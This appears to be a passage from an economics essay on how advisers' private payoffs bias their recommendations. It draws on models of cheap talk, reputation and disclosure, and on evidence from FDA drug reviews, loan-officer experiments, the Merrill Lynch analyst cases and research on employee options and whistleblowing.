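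Estimates of the harm are lopsided too. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting compare two well-known cases. A controversial memorandum by an FDA epidemiologist attributed 27,000 to 55,000 deaths between 1999 and 2003 to the painkiller Vioxx, which the agency had approved. Critics of delay cite an estimate that the late arrival of one beta-blocker, a heart drug, caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting point out that this second estimate was not based on a rigorous statistical method and that they knew of no attempt to replicate it.

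The reply is that delay has become visible. Patients with a serious disease know they are waiting, and so do the drug's maker and its investors. Even *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* concedes that officials faced some criticism for withholding drugs from AIDS patients, because those patients were organised and vocal. Carpenter found more generally that, after allowing for many clinical factors, the FDA reviewed drugs faster when a richer organisation represented patients with the disease and when the media covered the disease more.

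Blame for withholding a good drug lowers an official's ratio, just as blame for missing a rival's success lowers an adviser's. Consider an official who has the over-cautious adviser's payoffs and would lose 4 if people noticed that a good drug had been withheld. The official's ratio is 9 if there is no chance of anyone noticing, 3 if there is an even chance, and 1.8 if people are certain to notice. A ratio of 1.8 gives a threshold of 0.64. The critics' argument is therefore stronger for some diseases than for others, and it is weakest where patients are organised.

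Deadlines put a different kind of pressure on officials, much like the hold penalty of 4, because a late decision brings criticism whether the drug is good or bad. In 1992 Congress introduced fees from drug companies together with deadlines for reviews. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) quotes Carpenter as saying that investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in as a deadline approaches. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then later had more safety problems, including withdrawals and severe warnings.

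Either a lower threshold or hurried work would produce that result. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that reviewers cut short their final discussions and their planning of warnings and labels. The finding is also compatible with the critics' claim that the overall rate of withdrawals did not rise in the 1990s, because it concerns drugs approved at a particular point in the review. The evidence does rule out the simple view that officials have to fear only approving a bad drug.

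### Reputation for ability

Blame can arise when employers try to work out who is good at the job, even if no one decides to punish the adviser.

Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) is the standard model of this process. A manager's output depends on talent, effort and luck, and nobody, including the manager, knows how talented the manager is. Employers see only the output and set next year's pay by the talent they infer from it. The manager therefore works hard even without a bonus, in order to look talented. Employers expect this effort and allow for it, so it doesn't raise their estimate of the manager's talent, but working less would lower it. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected several mathematical errors in the model and found that its results still held qualitatively. Holmström concluded that career motives can help or harm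 the firm, depending on how closely the return on the manager's reputation matches the return on the firm's money.

An adviser's payoffs from a release can differ from the firm's. Suppose that half of all advisers are able, and that 99 per cent of the products they recommend for release work, compared with 81 per cent of those recommended by other advisers. Employers therefore expect 90 per cent of releases to work. A success raises the probability that an adviser is able from 50 to 55 per cent, and a failure cuts it to 5 per cent. If future pay is proportional to that probability, and employers learn nothing from a hold, an adviser who recommends release stands to gain 5 points or lose 45. This gives the over-cautious adviser's ratio of 9 even if no manager is vindictive.

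The result is general. Before the outcome is known, the possible changes in employers' opinion must average out to zero. If employers expect a proportion e of releases to work, then

e × gain in standing = (1 − e) × loss in standing,

so the adviser's loss-to-gain ratio is e/(1 − e), and the adviser's threshold is simply e, the success rate that employers expect. Where nearly every release works, a success proves little and a failure is damning. Advisers who respond by recommending only the safest products push the expected success rate, and their own thresholds, higher still, at least until a habit of holding starts to look like a lack of ability.

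### Copying other advisers

Concern for reputation can also lead an adviser to ignore good evidence. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who want to look competent may copy other managers' investments and disregard their own information.

Suppose two firms consider similar products, one after the other, and each firm's adviser runs a test. Half of all advisers are able and get the right result 90 per cent of the time. The rest are right half the time, so a test is right 70 per cent of the time overall. The initial probability of success is 0.60. The first adviser's test is favourable, which raises the probability to 0.78, and the first firm releases. The second adviser's test is unfavourable, which cancels out the first result and returns the probability to 0.60, at which the second firm should hold.

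The first firm's release, however, will show everyone whether such a product works. If people take the second adviser's recommendation as a sign of what the test found, the probability that the adviser is able rises to 64 per cent after a correct recommendation and falls to 17 per cent after a wrong one, whether the error was a bad release or a mistaken hold. An adviser who cares only about looking right therefore has a ratio of 1 and a threshold of 0.50. Since 0.60 is above that, the second adviser recommends release. This has an expected cost to the firm of 60, and the firm gets no use from the second test it paid for.

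Scharfstein and Stein also assumed that able managers tend to receive the same evidence and make the same mistakes, so disagreement is itself a sign that one of the two is not able. They believed that copying required this assumption, but Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment with the same title, showed that it usually does not. When success and failure start out equally likely, two conflicting tests of this kind leave the second adviser indifferent, and shared mistakes are needed to make copying the better choice. At other starting probabilities, such as the 0.60 above, copying can arise without them.

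Advisers have more reason to copy each other when mistakes are shared, because an adviser who fails along with others looks less foolish than one who fails alone. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that it is "better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally" (reprinted in Marketplace, 2008). A profession may therefore stay cautious or eager regardless of its members' private evidence.

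### When the firm chooses the distorting pay

A firm's own pay scheme may cause the slanted advice that harms it. *Misselling through Agents* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2008) examines a firm whose sales agents have to find customers and then advise them whether the product suits them. An agent earns a salary plus a commission for each sale, but gets neither if the firm learns, for instance through a complaint, that the product didn't suit the customer.

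An agent who recommends a purchase stands to gain the commission, but will lose the salary if the customer complains that the product was unsuitable. The loss-to-gain ratio is therefore salary divided by commission, and the agent recommends the product when the odds against a complaint are higher than that ratio. Suppose half of all unsuitable sales lead to a complaint. With a salary of 4 and a commission of 1, the agent will accept up to a 20 per cent chance of a complaint, and so will sell to anyone for whom the product is at least 60 per cent likely to be suitable. To raise that threshold to 80 per cent, the firm would have to pay a salary nine times the commission.

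The firm cannot simply cut the commission, because agents would stop looking for customers. When an agent makes no sale, the firm cannot tell whether the agent failed to look or rightly advised a customer against buying. A higher standard also means fewer sales for the same amount of searching, so the firm has to raise the commission to keep agents looking, and then raise the salary by even more to keep them careful. Inderst and Ottaviani show that the firm sets a standard low enough that it expects to lose money on the most doubtful sales, because preventing them would cost more in pay. An owner who dealt with customers personally would turn those sales down.

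Good's firm would face the same difficulty if it asked its scientific adviser to look for inventions as well as judge them. If the adviser recommended no releases for a year, the reason might be high standards or little work, and a reward for finding good inventions would also reward approving doubtful ones.

In the model, the standard rises when the penalty for misselling is larger or the firm detects more of the bad sales, and it falls when customers are harder to find. It also rises if customers can see how the firm pays its agents, because they will pay more when they trust the advice. Merely promising careful advice would not have this effect, because once the firm had secured the higher price, it would gain by changing its agents' pay to encourage more sales.

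## What can a firm learn from advice it knows to be slanted?

So far the firm has done what the adviser recommended. A firm that knows the adviser's payoffs can do better by working out which inventions the adviser would recommend releasing, and then asking whether the average invention in that group is good enough to release.

### Cheap talk

Economists call advice cheap talk when the adviser gives up nothing by offering it and nobody can check it at the time. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain why such advice can still carry information. They imagine a job applicant who knows whether her ability is high or low. If an easy job would bore her when her ability is high, and a hard job would overwhelm her when it is low, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. But if the hard job pays more and she wants it whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing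 from her claim to high ability.

Most advisers fall between these extremes. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that an adviser whose interests partly differ from the listener's will in effect reveal only a range that contains the true figure. The advice can be more informative when their interests are closer.

Suppose a firm must choose how widely to release a product, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everyone), and its best choice equals p, the probability of success. The adviser always wants a release 0.1 wider than that. All values of p are equally likely, and each party's loss is the square of the distance between the actual release and its own best choice. The firm cannot trust an exact figure from the adviser. If it did, an adviser who thought p was 0.50 would say 0.60. If the firm learned to subtract 0.1, the adviser would say 0.70.

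But the firm can trust two vague messages. The adviser says "low" when p is below 0.30 and "high" when it is above, and the firm sets the release at the average of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who thinks p is 0.20 would like a release of 0.30. The only way to exaggerate is to say "high", but that would produce a release of 0.65, which is further from 0.30 than 0.15 is, so the adviser honestly says "low".

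If the adviser wanted a release 0.01 wider than the firm's best choice, up to seven ranges would be possible. The maximum falls to three at 0.05 and two at 0.1, and from 0.25 upwards the adviser cannot tell the firm anything.

Even when useful advice is possible, the firm may ignore it. An adviser who expects to be ignored has no reason to choose words carefully, so the firm is right not to listen. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd when the two sides share a language and have no reason to deceive each other.

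### Release or hold

In Good's example the firm has only two decisions, so it can use only two messages. Asking for a probability, as Good advised, doesn't change this, because the adviser can still pick a figure that secures the decision they prefer.

The firm from the earlier example gains 100 from a success, loses 300 from a failure and has a threshold of 0.75. All values of p are again equally likely. Without advice, the firm would hold everything, because the average p is 0.50. The table shows what the firm learns from advisers with different thresholds.

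| Adviser's threshold | Average p behind "release" | Average p behind "hold" | What the firm does | Firm's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 (over-eager) | 0.67 | 0.17 | Always holds | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Gains nothing by listening | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | Follows both messages | 8.0 |
| 0.75 (same as the firm's) | 0.875 | 0.375 | Follows both messages | 12.5 |
| 0.90 (over-cautious) | 0.95 | 0.45 | Follows both messages | 8.0 |

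An obedient firm lost 22.2 per invention with the over-eager adviser, but this firm loses nothing, because it ignores the advice. The over-cautious adviser is worth 8.0, as before. The firm knows that this adviser turns down some good inventions, but it cannot tell which, and the average rejected invention is still not worth releasing.

More generally, let a be the adviser's threshold and t the firm's. When the adviser says "release", p averages (1 + a)/2, so the firm follows the advice only if a is above 2t − 1, which is 0.50 here. When the adviser says "hold", p averages a/2, so the firm follows the advice only if a is below 2t. Every adviser meets this second condition when t is above one half.

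Being ignored also hurts the over-eager adviser, who gains 2 from a success and loses 1 from a failure. This adviser would average 0.67 per invention if the firm always followed the advice, and nothing if the firm always held. If the adviser could promise to say "release" only when p is above 0.60, the adviser would gain 0.56 on average and the firm 8.0. But once the firm believed the promise, the adviser would be better off breaking it for an invention with a p of 0.50. An adviser who expects to be consulted for years might keep the promise to stay credible.

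The result also depends on which inventions reach the adviser. For the firm whose engineers discard weak ideas, so that p is always between 0.80 and 1, obeying the over-cautious adviser reduced the average gain from 60 to 40. A firm that allows for the slant avoids this loss by releasing even when the adviser says "hold", because p averages 0.85 in those cases.

### When a biased adviser beats a neutral one

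In the table, the over-cautious adviser is worth 8.0 to the firm, while the apparently neutral adviser, who has a threshold of 0.50 and treats a bad release and a missed success as equally serious, is worth nothing. The firm already leans towards holding, so it needs a strong reason to change its mind, such as a "release" recommendation from an adviser who is reluctant to give one.

Calvert (1985), in *The Value of Biased Information*, made this argument about political leaders. He showed that a rational decision-maker who receives imperfect advice should sometimes seek it from a source that shares their leaning, even if that source is no cheaper to consult. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy, where a warning from an adviser who normally favours a proposal can alert a leader to dangers in a way a neutral adviser's cannot.

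If the firm would release by default, the opposite bias, toward release, is the useful one. Suppose success is worth 300 and failure costs 100, so the firm's threshold is 0.25. When the over-cautious adviser says "hold", p averages 0.45, so the firm releases anyway. An adviser with a threshold of 0.10 is over-eager even by this firm's standards. But p averages only 0.05 when that adviser says "hold", so the firm should hold. Following this advice raises the firm's average gain from 100 to 108.

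Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, derive an equivalent condition. When a policy-maker is inclined to go ahead with a project, advice not to proceed has no effect if the adviser is too strongly opposed to it. They also find that the best adviser has exactly the policy-maker's leaning. Calvert's argument therefore supports preferring some biased advisers to a neutral adviser, but not to one who shares the firm's threshold.

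People do not always choose the more useful source. In *Audi Alteram Partem*, Montanari and Nunnari (2024) asked 201 Americans to guess whether a ball drawn from an urn was blue or red. Participants first chose one of two experts to consult. Some experts knew the colour and reported it truthfully, while the rest always named their own favourite colour. If an expert who favoured blue said "red", the ball was therefore certain to be red.

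Most of the balls were blue, so when the two experts were equally reliable, the one who favoured blue was the correct choice, and participants made it in 66 to 70 per cent of decisions. When the expert who favoured red was more reliable, they chose the one who favoured blue only 24 per cent of the time, whether 60 or 80 per cent of the balls were blue. With 80 per cent blue balls, choosing the red-favouring expert was a mistake. That expert said "red" for 30 per cent of the blue balls, so blue was still the better guess even after hearing "red". Consulting that expert left the chance of a correct guess at 80 per cent, while consulting the less reliable one would have raised it to 86. A firm that simply hires the adviser with the best record could make the same mistake.

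### Evidence the firm can check

Advisers often have test results as well as opinions. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from models in which an adviser can withhold information but cannot lie about it. The firm should want a different adviser in each case.

Suppose the adviser in the example can run a test that reveals p, and can hide the result but not fake it. The over-eager adviser shows the firm every result above 0.75, because the firm will then release. If the adviser shows nothing, the firm infers that p is below 0.75 and holds. Although this adviser's opinions are useless to the firm, the test results let it make the right decision every time and gain the full 12.5. The over-cautious adviser hides results between 0.75 and 0.90, because showing them would lead to a release that the adviser doesn't want, so the firm still gains only 8.0.

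The over-eager adviser also has more reason to run the test, gaining 0.41 from it on average, compared with 0.05 for the over-cautious adviser. If the result went straight to the firm, the over-cautious adviser would expect to lose 0.06 and so would avoid even a free test. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2024) describes a related point by Matthews and Postlewaite, that requiring sellers to disclose any evidence about quality can remove their reason to test for it.

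This works only if the firm treats silence as bad news. Like the advisers in the example, laboratory participants in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information.

### Advisers with different opinions

In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) ask whether a firm should choose an adviser who wants the same result as the firm but starts with a different belief about how to achieve it. In their model, the adviser must work to find evidence and can then show or hide it.

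Suppose a firm thinks the best price for a product is £10 and its adviser thinks it is £11. Both measure the harm from a wrong price by the square of the error, and both are uncertain, with a variance of 1. A market study would move each estimate halfway towards its result and halve the variance. An adviser who agreed with the firm would expect the study to reduce the average squared error from 1 to 0.5, a gain of 0.5. The adviser who disagrees expects a loss of 2 without the study, 1 from uncertainty and 1 from the £1 disagreement. The study would halve the disagreement to 50p and reduce this adviser's expected loss to 0.75, a gain of 1.25. The chance to persuade the firm therefore makes the study two and a half times as valuable to this adviser.

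The firm's suspicion gives the adviser a second motive to work harder. If the adviser says that the study found nothing, the firm suspects that the adviser is hiding evidence for a lower price and sets the price below £10, which the adviser wants to avoid.

The drawback is that the adviser does hide moderately unfavourable results, as the firm suspects. The adviser still reports extremely unfavourable ones, because those change the adviser's mind too. Che and Kartik prove that when the difference of opinion is small, the adviser's extra effort is worth more to the firm than the lost information. If the firm did not need to encourage effort, it would do best with an adviser who agreed with it.

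This result does not carry over to Good's adviser, who differs from the firm in payoffs. An adviser who merely prefers a higher price has no reason to expect the study to support one, so the motive to persuade disappears. In Che and Kartik's numerical example, a small difference in payoffs makes the firm worse off, and only a large one makes the adviser work hard enough to compensate. Decisions with only two options can be different, as the over-eager adviser's test shows. In Gerardi and Yariv's work on juries, which Che and Kartik cite, a juror strongly biased against the default verdict is often the best choice, because new evidence can only help that juror.

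Che and Kartik recommend that the firm keep the decision, because an adviser who makes it has no need to persuade anyone. Deimen and Szalay (2017) also find that asking for advice can work better than delegating when the expert chooses what to learn. But Dessein showed that delegating can be better if the adviser already has the information and the conflict is small, because vague advice leaves out some of what the adviser knows.

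### Early warnings

An adviser who also works on the project has another reason to keep quiet. *Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) models an employee who first chooses how hard to work and then privately learns how likely the project is to succeed. The firm wants to hear bad news early so that it can cancel. If only success earns a bonus, an employee whose project will probably fail will say nothing, since even a small chance of the bonus is better than none.

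The firm therefore has to pay for an honest warning, less than it pays for success but more than it pays for a failure that nobody warned about. Suppose success earns a bonus of 120, an unwarned failure earns nothing, and the firm wants to cancel every project with less than a 50% chance of success. It must then pay 60 for a warning. An employee who puts the chance at 40% expects only 48 from keeping quiet and will warn the firm, whereas one who puts it at 60% expects 72 and will carry on.

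But the payment also rewards employees whose projects are failing because they did little work. Suppose that with careless work, p is drawn at random from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. With careful work, p is the higher of two such draws, which raises its average from 0.50 to 0.67. The effort of careful work is as bad for the employee as losing 10. The firm gains 500 from a success and loses 500 from a failure, so its own threshold is 0.50. The table compares three policies that are just generous enough to make careful work worthwhile for the employee.

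| When the firm cancels | Success bonus | Payment for a warning | Average total payment | Losses avoided by cancelling | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60 | None | 40 | 0 | 127 |
| Below 0.30 | 77 | 23 | 52 | 27 | 142 |
| Below 0.50 | 120 | 60 | 85 | 42 | 123 |

The firm does best here by letting some projects continue even though it expects to lose money on them. Levitt and Snyder prove that this holds generally when the firm wants careful work. The promise to continue is hard to keep, because once an employee has admitted that a project has a 40 per cent chance of success, the firm would rather cancel it. A firm that cannot commit to this promise must cancel every project with less than a 50 per cent chance, and in this example it would be better off never asking for warnings.

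A firm can get honest warnings at little cost if it can act on them and still see how the project turns out. For example, it might respond to bad news by licensing a rival technology as a backup while letting its own project run. It can then pay the employee only for success, and the employee loses nothing by giving an honest warning.

### What the firm may not know, or want to know

The calculations above assume that the firm knows the adviser's threshold. Suppose instead that it thinks the adviser is equally likely to be over-eager or over-cautious. The over-eager adviser says "release" far more often, so the average p given that message is only 0.70, and the firm ignores it. The same message would be strong evidence for releasing if the firm knew the adviser was over-cautious, but the firm must be at least 74 per cent sure of that before it can act on the message.

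These models also assume that the firm reasons correctly. Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, argues that people usually need experience of similar situations to reach the outcomes the models predict. In experiments with unfamiliar games, people rarely reason that far ahead, and models in which they think only a few steps ahead fit better. A firm that assumes the over-eager adviser shares its threshold will take "release" to mean an average p of 0.875. The true average is 0.67, so the firm loses an average of 33 on each release. But Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts.

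Managers may also discourage bad news without meaning to. *Ignorance is bliss* (Sun, 2019) describes a manager who has chosen a project carefully and is confident in it. If an employee then reports a problem, the manager doubts the employee's competence instead of the project, and may dismiss the employee. Employees who expect this reaction report fewer problems.

In other organisations, the people in charge may have little use for the information. Levitt and Snyder suggest police departments as an anecdotal example: officers face severe punishment when problems come to light, so they rarely report bad news to their superiors, but a police chief or mayor may gain little from hearing it.

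Finally, a manager may want advice mainly to persuade someone else. Levitt and Snyder mention managers who hire consultants to support a position the managers already hold. But if the audience knows the consultant's leanings, a friendly consultant may be useless. Suppose a chief executive has a threshold of 0.60 but needs approval from a board with a threshold of 0.85. When an adviser who shares the chief executive's threshold says "release", p averages 0.80, so the board refuses. To convince the board, the chief executive needs an adviser with a threshold of at least 0.70, who will advise against some inventions the chief executive would have released.

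Letterie and Swank find the same trade-off for a policy-maker who needs parliament's approval. When parliament is strongly sceptical, the policy-maker chooses an adviser whose views are closer to parliament's. The need to convince an audience can therefore lead to more cautious advice, if the audience knows the adviser's views.

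## How strongly do private payoffs change advice in practice?

The advisers in these models know the probability of success, p, and choose what to say about it. A private payoff changes the adviser's threshold but not p. Good's remedy, in which the firm asks only for p, works only if the adviser knows p and will state it. Evidence from experiments, banks and stockbroking suggests that private payoffs change advice, though often by less than pure self-interest would predict, and that they can also change what the adviser believes.

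### A shifted threshold and a shifted belief

In the running example, the firm should hold an invention that has a 60 per cent chance of working, based on its test results, but the over-eager adviser recommends releasing it.

If the adviser still believes the chance of success is 60 per cent, the private payoff has changed only the threshold for recommending release. The firm can ask how likely success is, and an honest answer will lead it to hold. But the hope of a bonus may have led the adviser to interpret every doubtful result favourably and arrive at 80 per cent. An honest answer then doesn't help, because at 80 per cent the firm expects to gain 20 from release and goes ahead, even though the evidence points to an expected loss of 60.

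The firm cannot tell from an adviser's recommendations whether the adviser is overestimating the odds of success or requiring lower odds than the firm would. Raising a probability from 60 to 80 per cent raises the odds from 1.5 to 4, a factor of about 2.7. An adviser who inflates the odds by that factor but applies the firm's threshold of 3 will recommend release whenever the evidence supports odds above about 1.1. An adviser with accurate beliefs, whose personal payoffs lower the threshold to about 1.1, will recommend the same releases.

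To tell the two apart, one has to see what advisers think when the payoff doesn't apply, for example when they write privately to a colleague, give an estimate that nobody pays them for, or choose for themselves with their own money.

### Advice after the bonus has gone

Chen and Gesche used the last of these methods in *Persistent bias in advice-giving*. They paid advisers a bonus for recommending a lottery to a less-informed client. The lottery was a poor choice for anyone who didn't enjoy risk. The advisers then chose an option for themselves and made a recommendation to a second client, with no bonus for either. They chose the risky lottery, and recommended it again, up to six times as often as advisers in a control group who had never been offered a bonus.

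Advisers who recommended the lottery only for the money would have had no reason to keep recommending it, let alone to choose it themselves. A wish to look consistent could explain the second recommendation, but it explains the personal choice less well, because that choice exposed the advisers themselves to the risk.

The bonus may have changed how attractive the gamble looked rather than the advisers' estimates of p, since people who know a lottery's odds have little room to deceive themselves about them. Good's firm could cope with that, because it supplies the values itself. With a new invention nobody knows the odds, so the same favourable feeling could raise an adviser's estimate of p.

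The "up to six times" figure is also the largest of the differences, and a ratio does not show how common the behaviour was. Rises from 2 to 12 per cent and from 15 to 90 per cent are both sixfold. A second recommendation within one experiment does not show how long the bias lasts outside it either. Chen and Gesche (2016), in *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice*, nevertheless suggested that commissions might go on biasing advisers in Britain even after a reform called the Retail Distribution Review had banned commission-based financial advice.

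### Loan officers under different pay schemes

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011) had 206 loan officers from Indian banks, typically with ten years' experience, judge real applications for small business loans. A bank had already processed these applications, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid. The officers saw only the information the bank had when it first considered each application.

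Each session contained six files: four loans that borrowers had repaid, one loan that had gone bad and one application that the bank had turned down. The researchers randomly assigned each officer a pay scheme for each session. Approving a loan corresponds to release, and declining it corresponds to hold. The officers decided rather than advised, but their payoffs have the same structure as an adviser's.

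Under the basic scheme, an officer earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that the borrower repaid, nothing for approving one that went bad, and 10 for declining. By the formula that allows for payoffs from holding, the ratio is (10 − 0)/(20 − 10), or 1, and the threshold is 0.50. The bank's own threshold must have been well above that, because it earned a margin of around 30 per cent on its lending and the researchers assumed that it recovered 10 per cent of a defaulted loan. In theory, the basic scheme already made officers too willing to approve loans. A second scheme paid them for every loan they approved, good or bad, and a third combined a reward for good loans with a penalty for bad ones.

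| Pay scheme | Threshold of a purely self-interested officer | Share of loans approved | Profit per approved loan, compared with the basic scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.50 | 71% | – |
| Bonus for every approval | None: approves everything | About 79% | Lower by up to 5% of the median loan |
| Reward for good loans, penalty for bad | Above 0.50 | 67–71% | Higher by about 3% of the median loan |

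The bonus for every approval is the clearest test of how strongly private payoffs change advice. Officers who cared only about the money would have approved every file, raising the approval rate by 29 percentage points over the basic scheme. The actual increase was about 8 points, a little over a quarter of that. Cole and colleagues attribute the restraint to concern for careers or reputation, which apparently persisted even though no employer was judging the result of the experiment. The bonus still hurt the bank, because approvals of bad loans rose sharply.

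The same experiment gives some evidence that the approval bonus also affected officers' beliefs. While reading each file, officers scored the applicant on 15 criteria, which produced a rating from 0 to 100. The researchers reminded them that the ratings would not affect their pay and that session staff would never review the ratings. Officers on the approval bonus still rated the same applicants more favourably. The main results put the inflation at up to 0.16 standard deviations, although the paper's introduction gives up to 0.3. If ratings follow a bell curve, an average applicant, who would normally rank above 50 per cent of the others, would rank above 56 per cent with an increase of 0.16 and above 62 per cent with an increase of 0.3.

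Cole and colleagues offer several explanations and cannot choose between them. Officers on the bonus may have looked less hard for warning signs and so found fewer. They may have feared looking foolish if they approved an applicant they had rated poorly. Or they may have disliked the thought of approving bad loans and persuaded themselves that the loans were good.

The explanation that officers searched less has the least support. Officers on the bonus did not read significantly fewer sections of the files, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real drop. If the fear of looking foolish explains the ratings, officers knew the truth but wrote something else. Under the other two explanations, they believed what they wrote, so they would have given the bank the wrong probability even if it had asked for an honest one. Whichever explanation is right, a bank that used these ratings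 to check its lending would think a worse set of loans was safer than it was.

The experiment is a limited guide to working life. Average pay for a session was about one and a half hours' wages, and no one could lose their job over a mistake. The officers never met the applicants and did not have to find customers, unlike the sales agents in Inderst and Ottaviani's model. However, evidence from ordinary lending supports the experiment's findings. Cole and colleagues cite work by Agarwal and Ben-David on a US bank that changed its pay scheme, where rewards for volume led to riskier lending and worse loan performance.

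### Analysts who did not believe their own ratings

Stock analysts at large financial firms publish ratings that tell investors whether to buy a company's shares. *Fiduciary Duties and the Analyst Scandals* (Fisch, 2007) explains why investors do not simply pay for this research. Good research is expensive, anyone who finds an underpriced share can profit more by buying it than by selling the information, and the information loses its value soon after the first customers have it. Firms therefore funded research partly from investment banking, which helps companies sell their shares. The companies that analysts rated were often current or potential banking clients, and they liked favourable coverage.

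Henry Blodget led the group covering internet companies at Merrill Lynch from 1999 to 2001. In September 2000 the firm published a favourable rating of Internet Capital Group. Two weeks later Blodget wrote in a private e-mail, "This has been a disaster", and said he saw nothing that would turn the company around soon, according to *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated; Henry M. Blodget*, an account of the case by the SEC, the US markets regulator. Fisch reports that Blodget and other Merrill analysts privately called shares they were promoting "dogs" and a "powder keg".

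NASD, which regulated US brokers, found that Merrill's reports on two internet companies broke anti-fraud rules and that its reports on five others contradicted the analysts' negative private views. Merrill accepted the entry of these findings without admitting or denying them.

The analysts' beliefs seem to have stayed the same while their threshold for saying "buy" fell. Fisch adds that some analysts traded shares on their own account against their public recommendations. Chen and Gesche's advisers, by contrast, chose for themselves the option they had recommended to others. The analysts knew enough to give investors an accurate estimate, so Good's request for a probability would have failed because they weren't honest.

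An adviser's private payoff can be something other than money. The SEC alleged that Jack Grubman, a telecommunications analyst at Salomon, recommended AT&T to get his children into a sought-after nursery school. Comparing salaries and bonuses would not have revealed that gain.

Regulators selected these e-mails because they were damaging, so the e-mails cannot show how often analysts wrote one thing and thought another. There is also no total to compare the seven companies with. People exaggerate in private messages, and an analyst can learn something new in two weeks. The case does show that professional advisers can spend years giving public advice that differs greatly from what they privately believe, even when their customers have some idea of the problem.

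Some of those customers could correct for the bias. Analysts were more likely to stop covering a company than to publish a bad rating, which they disliked doing, so institutional investors learned to treat the end of coverage as a signal to sell. A firm draws the same inference from silence when an over-eager adviser hides a test result. Ordinary investors reacted differently from institutions, and many probably took "buy" at face value.

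Another difference is that Good's adviser harms the employer, whereas Merrill's analysts were useful to a firm that wanted banking business and harmed the investors who read their ratings. Fisch asks whether such analysts are better thought of as salespeople, since people expect a used-car dealer to praise a car. The comparison works only if buyers know they are talking to a dealer, and the analysts presented their research as objective.

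### Share options and keeping quiet

An employee who discovers that the company is inflating its results can report it or say nothing. Saying nothing has the same effect as recommending release, because the misleading accounts stay in use. Stock options make silence more valuable to the employee, because exposing the accounts would probably lower the share price.

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, looked for this effect among ordinary staff. Their sample, as Posner (2016) describes it, was 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 US companies between 1996 and 2011. During the misreporting, these companies granted ordinary employees options on an average of 2.49 per cent of their shares, compared with 1.62 per cent at similar control companies. Companies where an employee blew the whistle had granted options on 1.37 per cent of their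 shares, compared with 2.44 per cent where nobody did.

Call and colleagues conclude that companies discourage whistleblowing by giving employees a reason to stay quiet. But the companies chose their own pay schemes, so the study cannot separate the effect of options from other differences between the companies. Those that rely heavily on options may also have different employees, faster growth or more secretive managers. The misreporting companies were already granting options on 2.17 per cent of their shares before the violations began. If grants at the control companies were steady, nearly two thirds of the gap between the misreporting companies' 2.49 per cent and the control companies' 1.62 per cent existed before the violations.

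The sums per person also look small. Suppose a company's shares are worth $1 billion and it has 5,000 employees. Raising the grant from 1.37 to 2.44 per cent gives each employee options on an extra $2,140 of shares, and the options are worth less than that. A whistleblower risks losing a job and the goodwill of colleagues, which matters far more. Options on this scale could sway only someone who was already close to undecided, unless the company gave most of them to the few people who knew of the wrongdoing. The paper claims only an effect "on the margin".

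Sloan, in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, called the evidence largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects, and wanted further work to rule out other explanations and understand the employees' motives. Call and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not observe why anyone stayed silent. Some employees may have known about the misreporting and kept quiet for money, as a shifted threshold would predict. Others may never have let themselves notice it because they had much to gain from good results. The data are consistent with both explanations, and also with the options having had no influence.

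Speaking out harmed the employees in this study, and they were almost never paid for it. Posner notes that the SEC's programme of large rewards for whistleblowers took effect only in August 2011, after nearly all the cases in the sample.

### Penalties and over-caution

The researchers in the loan experiment could also identify some mistaken holds, in which an officer turned down a borrower who had repaid, because the bank had made most of the loans.

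The scheme with penalties, where one would expect over-caution, reduced total approvals by no more than 3.6 percentage points. Under this scheme, an officer who approved two bad loans and declined four good ones in a session would have incurred a penalty of 200 rupees, about an hour and a half's wages for a typical participant. Approvals of bad loans fell by 11 points, which accounts for about half of the drop in total approvals even though only one file in six was a bad loan. On the remaining files, approvals fell by roughly 2 points at most. Profit on each approved loan rose by $149 to $176, on a median loan of about $6,400.

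Officers facing penalties avoided approving files on which other officers disagreed. This was mostly good judgement rather than defensiveness, because disagreement about a file was strongly associated with default. When each extra section of a file cost them 3 rupees, they also bought about one more section than officers on the basic scheme, who read about four.

A moderate penalty therefore made these officers more careful without making them much more timid. Heavier penalties might not do the same, because losing a career is very different from losing a morning's extra pay. The evidence that blame makes people over-cautious consists mainly of individual cases and self-reports, such as the FDA supervisor's delay over insulin and clinicians' answers about defensive medicine. The evidence for over-eagerness includes at least one randomised experiment with professionals.

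The share of correct decisions is a poor measure of an adviser's worth, because one bad loan can cancel the profit from several good ones. The officers were right in 64 per cent of cases. Approving every file would have been right in at least 67 per cent, since four of every six borrowers repaid, but it would have let through every bad loan.

Delaying payment weakened the penalties' effect. Officers on the penalty scheme bought 1.2 more sections of each file than officers on the basic scheme when the researchers paid at once, but 0.5 fewer when the same payments came three months later. Many products take much longer than that to fail. The experiment cannot separate the effect of impatience from that of the lower real value of later money, but either would affect an adviser in the same way.

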